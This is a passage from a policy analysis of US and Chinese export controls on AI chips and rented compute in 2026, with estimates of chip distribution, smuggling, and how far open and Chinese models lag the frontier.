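The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the sender knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to such companies. This includes computing power provided indirectly, so the requirement still applies if the Johor company rents through a reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

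Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or H200s. At half their peak speed, 760 of these chips would take over eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only a little over three months to pre-train a model like V3. A cluster below the threshold could therefore train a decent model in a few months, but not a frontier model.

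A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 chips at each of several sites. To prevent this, the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. This should cover most attempts to split a training run across sites, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. Serving a model is easier to split, since separate copies can answer different users without communicating.

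The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents a large number of them to the Johor company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Sellers and operators must find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

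The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not see the same security threat in them. The exemption may be hard to supervise, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and the company renting them out may see only that they are in use.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows but does not wholly reverse the bureau's old position on cloud computing. The bureau still licenses the movement of chips, not each session of remote use, which probably explains how it could act without waiting for Congress. Selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents computing inside the United States appears to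 fall outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would bring such rentals under control.

Lawyers may still challenge the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, and a challenger could quote McCormick's remark that the bureau lacked authority.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with American parents are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction. The exemption does not cover the part of the rule about Chinese customers, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence for new chips if it meant to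 rent 1,000 of them to the company in the example.

The table summarises the Johor company's position, assuming that it does no military work and keeps the chips in Malaysia.

| Period | Buying 1,000 advanced chips | Renting 1,000 advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Lawful | Lawful |
| To 13 May 2025 | Forbidden without a licence | Lawful |
| To 15 January 2026 | Unclear to sellers, though the bureau later said the requirement had never lapsed | Lawful |
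| To 31 May 2026 | Still unclear to some sellers, though the H200 rule kept refusal as the default | Lawful |
| To 19 November 2026 | Forbidden without a licence, as the bureau had now confirmed | Lawful |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Forbidden without a licence | New chips for this purpose need a licence; operators already providing the service have until 17 February 2027 to get one |

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.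 If so, the timing of export controls depended partly on trade talks, which makes it hard for a data-centre owner in Johor to predict the next change.

### China's draft list

China began applying technology controls to AI well before its models could compete at the frontier. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology to its export-control catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 its commerce ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent maker that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with rules including those on technology exports. Those measures concerned sales of companies and their technology, but by the autumn, as the House chairmen noted, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on the best models themselves.

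On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

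The exemption for hosted access fits the usual logic of containment, since the weights stay in China. It also lets Chinese developers earn money from foreign customers. The US government had taken the opposite position on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

Exempting published technology is practical, since nobody can recall it. The January 2025 American rule exempted both past and future releases of weights, but China's draft seems stricter about future releases. It offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer might need permission before publishing a new model that uses a listed technology. Even a simplified procedure could let officials delay or refuse a release.

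The draft would not affect any copy of Kimi K3 that the Nairobi hospital already had, or its use of Moonshot's hosted service. Moonshot might need a Chinese licence to install an unpublished model for the hospital in a Kenyan data centre. Whether the hospital could download K3's successor would depend on the final list and on how officials treated open releases.

The list is still a draft, but companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). (MOFCOM is China's commerce ministry.) Registration is less demanding than licensing, and it will let the ministry see which companies are exporting which technologies before it settles the final rules.

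### Whether the controls slow training

Supporters of tighter American controls argue that computing power is one of the few things a rival cannot download. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that access to American chips in data centres outside China was fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. The rentals support this view, since a Chinese company would hardly accept the cost and legal risk of training in Malaysia if it could get enough good chips at home.

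That is decent evidence that chips are a constraint, but it does not show how long a control delays developers. A shortage may set back a frontier training run by months but hardly affect a developer who needs a few hundred chips to improve an existing model.

Evasion weakens the controls but does not make them useless. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the first controls underestimated how far companies could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, and that sellers could easily adjust or understate the connection speeds the controls relied on. The bureau later dropped that speed test. The November rule depends on knowing who owns the customer, and a company can hide its ownership behind intermediaries in several countries. But as with the customer checks proposed in 2024, a large training run is harder to hide than a small one. If Malaysia and other host countries cooperate,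 the new checks will probably work best against the largest runs, which matter most to the rule's purpose.

Some senators want to go further and have the Commerce Department track chips after sale. This would help find chips moved to China, but knowing a chip's location would not reveal who was renting it.

Local chips may undermine the controls more slowly but more permanently. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls aimed to hold Chinese factories at the older 14- to 16-nanometre generation. Making a phone processor is not the same as supplying AI chips in large numbers, but the case showed that a control on Chinese manufacturing could fail within a year. When data centres turn away Chinese customers, those customers also have more reason to buy from Huawei. The November rule is also meant to slow this substitution,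 by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in other countries.

H200 sales give Chinese developers more computing power now, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that they increase China's ability to develop better frontier models. A common argument for the sales, which may be true, is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will buy fewer Chinese ones, leaving Huawei less money to improve its own. Chips sold to China stay there permanently, whereas a foreign data centre can cut off a customer who rents them. If the aim is to slow Chinese training, large H200 sales could easily undo what the American limits on renting achieve.

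The rule also hurts other countries. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects it to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centres in Southeast Asia, most of all in Malaysia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). Some data centre owners built capacity for Chinese tenants when renting to them was lawful, and now need US government permission to keep those tenants.

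Malaysian developers with no ties to China also lose out. The Diffusion Rule would have let a Malaysian university buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the November rule mentions no such allowance. In July, the bureau had moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, so that buyers there could place more orders without a licence.

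The bureau has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, through measures such as import restrictions and a lower status under US export law. Malaysia said in November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips. Such a law could satisfy Washington and give Malaysia a better record of who uses the machines in the country, but Malaysia would pay to enforce another country's limits.

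## What the data show about who trains, serves and uses AI

The American limits on chips and rented computing rest on a prediction that a country with less compute will keep producing weaker models. Advocates of wider access predict that the use and development of AI will spread beyond a few countries as models become cheaper and easier to download. Researchers can now test both predictions against data, although chips and test scores are much easier to measure than the number of users.

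### Where the chips are

Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In October 2026 it used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips had ended up. *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

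Customs records depend on accurate declarations, and they don't show who owns a chip after it arrives. In April Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that ownership data don't show who uses the chips, since most frontier developers don't own the ones they train on. A chip that Microsoft owns in Malaysia and rents to a start-up in Indonesia would count as Malaysian in the customs data and American in the ownership data.

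An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the total performance of known AI supercomputers. The newer estimate tracks chips instead, so its lower figure for China is weak evidence of a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses so little about them.

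China's own chips have not made up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The computing power that chipmakers add worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a country whose supply grows more slowly will have a shrinking share of the total.

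Training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Many of the inputs are guesses, though. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

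Adding up compute also obscures small national models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 alone is about forty times the compute of South Korea's A.X K2, so a country could train several respectable models of its own and hardly change the chart.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly what the American laboratory xAI had at the time. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would be from about a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

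Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that a quarter of all smuggling is detected, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000.

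The two results agree fairly well, but both rest on limited evidence. Two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the allegedly diverted chips. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at about 450,000 H100-equivalents, but that estimate and Epoch AI's both drew on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so the similar totals are not independent confirmation.

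Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, could trace only 50 diverted shipments of NVIDIA chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, which suggests that outsiders can directly observe only a tiny part of the trade.

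Epoch AI's ownership data exclude smuggled chips, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Including the central estimate for smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's compute by about three percentage points, which would matter considerably to Chinese developers but leave the American lead intact. These figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

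### Whose models people adapt and pay for

China does much better on the models that other people build on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise changing it. A Stanford analysis, summarised in Provenance Brief's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* (2026), found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in distribution and adoption.

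The number of derivatives uploaded is a poor measure of how much a model is used. One enthusiast can upload dozens of versions that nobody runs, while a company that adapts Qwen for its own servers, as Airbnb did, need not upload any. The count also shows where a model came from but not where it runs, which in Airbnb's case is the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because downloads are free and the hosted versions are cheap. But the estimate does suggest that open Chinese models have done much more to spread development, in the sense of letting more people alter a model, than to earn money for their makers.

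Neither measure shows how use differs between rich and poor countries. Researchers would need providers' records of use by country, adjusted for population. Thirteen companies promised in New Delhi to publish aggregated findings on use. Even good records would miss people running downloaded models and assign customers who hide their location to the wrong country. For now, internet access rates give an upper limit on use, since even a free model cannot directly reach people who are offline.

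### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models lagged behind the world's leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch scores models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11.

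The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024, gives a cruder estimate of about seven months.

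Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why estimates of the lag vary so much. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On those scores it was five to eight months behind. But its true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, and a test that resolves this uncertainty in its favour will match it with newer models and show a shorter lag.

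Epoch AI thinks the true gap between open and closed models may be larger than it measured. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lagged further on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

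Tests of cyber skills show a lag in the same range. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

This lag is the "policymaking runway" that NTIA in 2024 wanted the government to measure. GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at about $1,000 per attack. Officials who first saw such an ability in a closed model would have had only about half a year to prepare before it appeared in one that anybody can download.

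### How far Chinese models are behind

Epoch AI compares countries in much the same way. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and measures how long it has been since the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. These figures are out of date because they were calculated before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and several have done so in Epoch AI's 2026 scores.

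For something newer, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

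By this method V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of about two months. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied by test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. But it committed to the tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

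Kimi K3 probably narrowed the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged in July that the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine. This was an informed opinion based largely on launch results. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It was much further behind in cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

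| What trails what | Source | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, many benchmarks | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Open behind closed, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | Undated | 8 to 10 |
| Open behind closed, cyber skills | Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open behind closed, cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
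| Chinese behind American, many benchmarks | Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | CAISI | April 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models | CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | Interconnects | July 2026 | 3 to 5 |

The lag of open models behind closed ones and the lag of Chinese models behind American ones are largely the same measurement. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so both comparisons are between models like Kimi and GLM and models like GPT and Claude. The scores alone can't show whether Kimi trails because its developer, Moonshot, has fewer chips or because American companies keep their best work closed.

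### What each approach got right

Containment predicts a lasting gap between the United States and China in both training capacity and capability. The prediction about capacity has held up well so far. There is about seven times as much compute in the United States as in China, and Huawei is far from making up the difference.

The gap in capability has lasted too, but it is surprisingly small. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that a tenfold American advantage in compute produces a lead of about seven months, and that even a short lead gives companies and the government time to strengthen their defences. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years. If capability depended on compute alone, and training runs grew as fast as chip sales, a country with a tenth of the compute would be roughly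 two and a half years behind rather than seven months.

Most of that difference has been made up, and better methods, published research, distillation and smuggled or rented chips could all have contributed. In its table, Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, over eighty times as many, yet K2.5 scored slightly higher. K2.5 came out six months later, and the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the difference would still be large even if that figure were several times too high. So the controls may well have preserved a lead of some months, which is much less than their supporters would expect from the gap in chips.

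If AI is being democratised, both its use and its development should spread beyond a few countries. Frontier pre-training has not spread, since the United States and China still account for almost all the compute used for it. Model adaptation has clearly spread. There are 100,000 versions of Qwen, and more than half of the 40 national projects that disclosed their method built on someone else's open weights. Whether use has spread is harder to judge. Prices have fallen and anyone can download a near-frontier model, but that shows what people could use, not what they do use, and a hospital without a server or a reliable connection gains little from it.

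### Why it is hard to say what caused this

Export controls are one of several reasons for the gap in chips. Before the 2022 controls, American companies already had more money, more cloud customers and a large network of data centres. The Chinese government also caused part of the shortage by restricting imports of the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American limits, after the United States allowed its sale again in July 2025.

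The two approaches also affect each other. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China turned to spreading cheap, near-frontier open models because it recognised its constraints, which the paper attributes largely to US export controls. If that is right, containment helped cause the spread of open models that its supporters now worry about. Qwen's popularity would then be partly a result of American policy and could not be counted simply as evidence for openness. Smuggling is similarly hard to interpret as evidence, since tighter controls give people more reason to smuggle.

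Comparisons between countries also don't establish why AI use is low in some of them, because a country where few people use AI may also have low incomes, unreliable electricity and languages that models handle badly. If a Kenyan hospital switched from an American service to K3 in August 2026, it might have wanted a lower price, better Swahili or protection against another shutdown like the one in June, and a download count would look the same in each case.

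The best evidence would come from comparing similar countries under different rules. The Diffusion Rule, which set a ceiling on chips for Poland but not for Germany, would have allowed such a comparison if the government had enforced it. Under the November 2026 rule, Brazil now needs licences for advanced chips and most of its neighbours don't, so in a year or two researchers could compare how quickly their data centres grow. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because the Bureau of Industry and Security chose Brazil for its higher risk of diversion, and American-owned buyers there are exempt.
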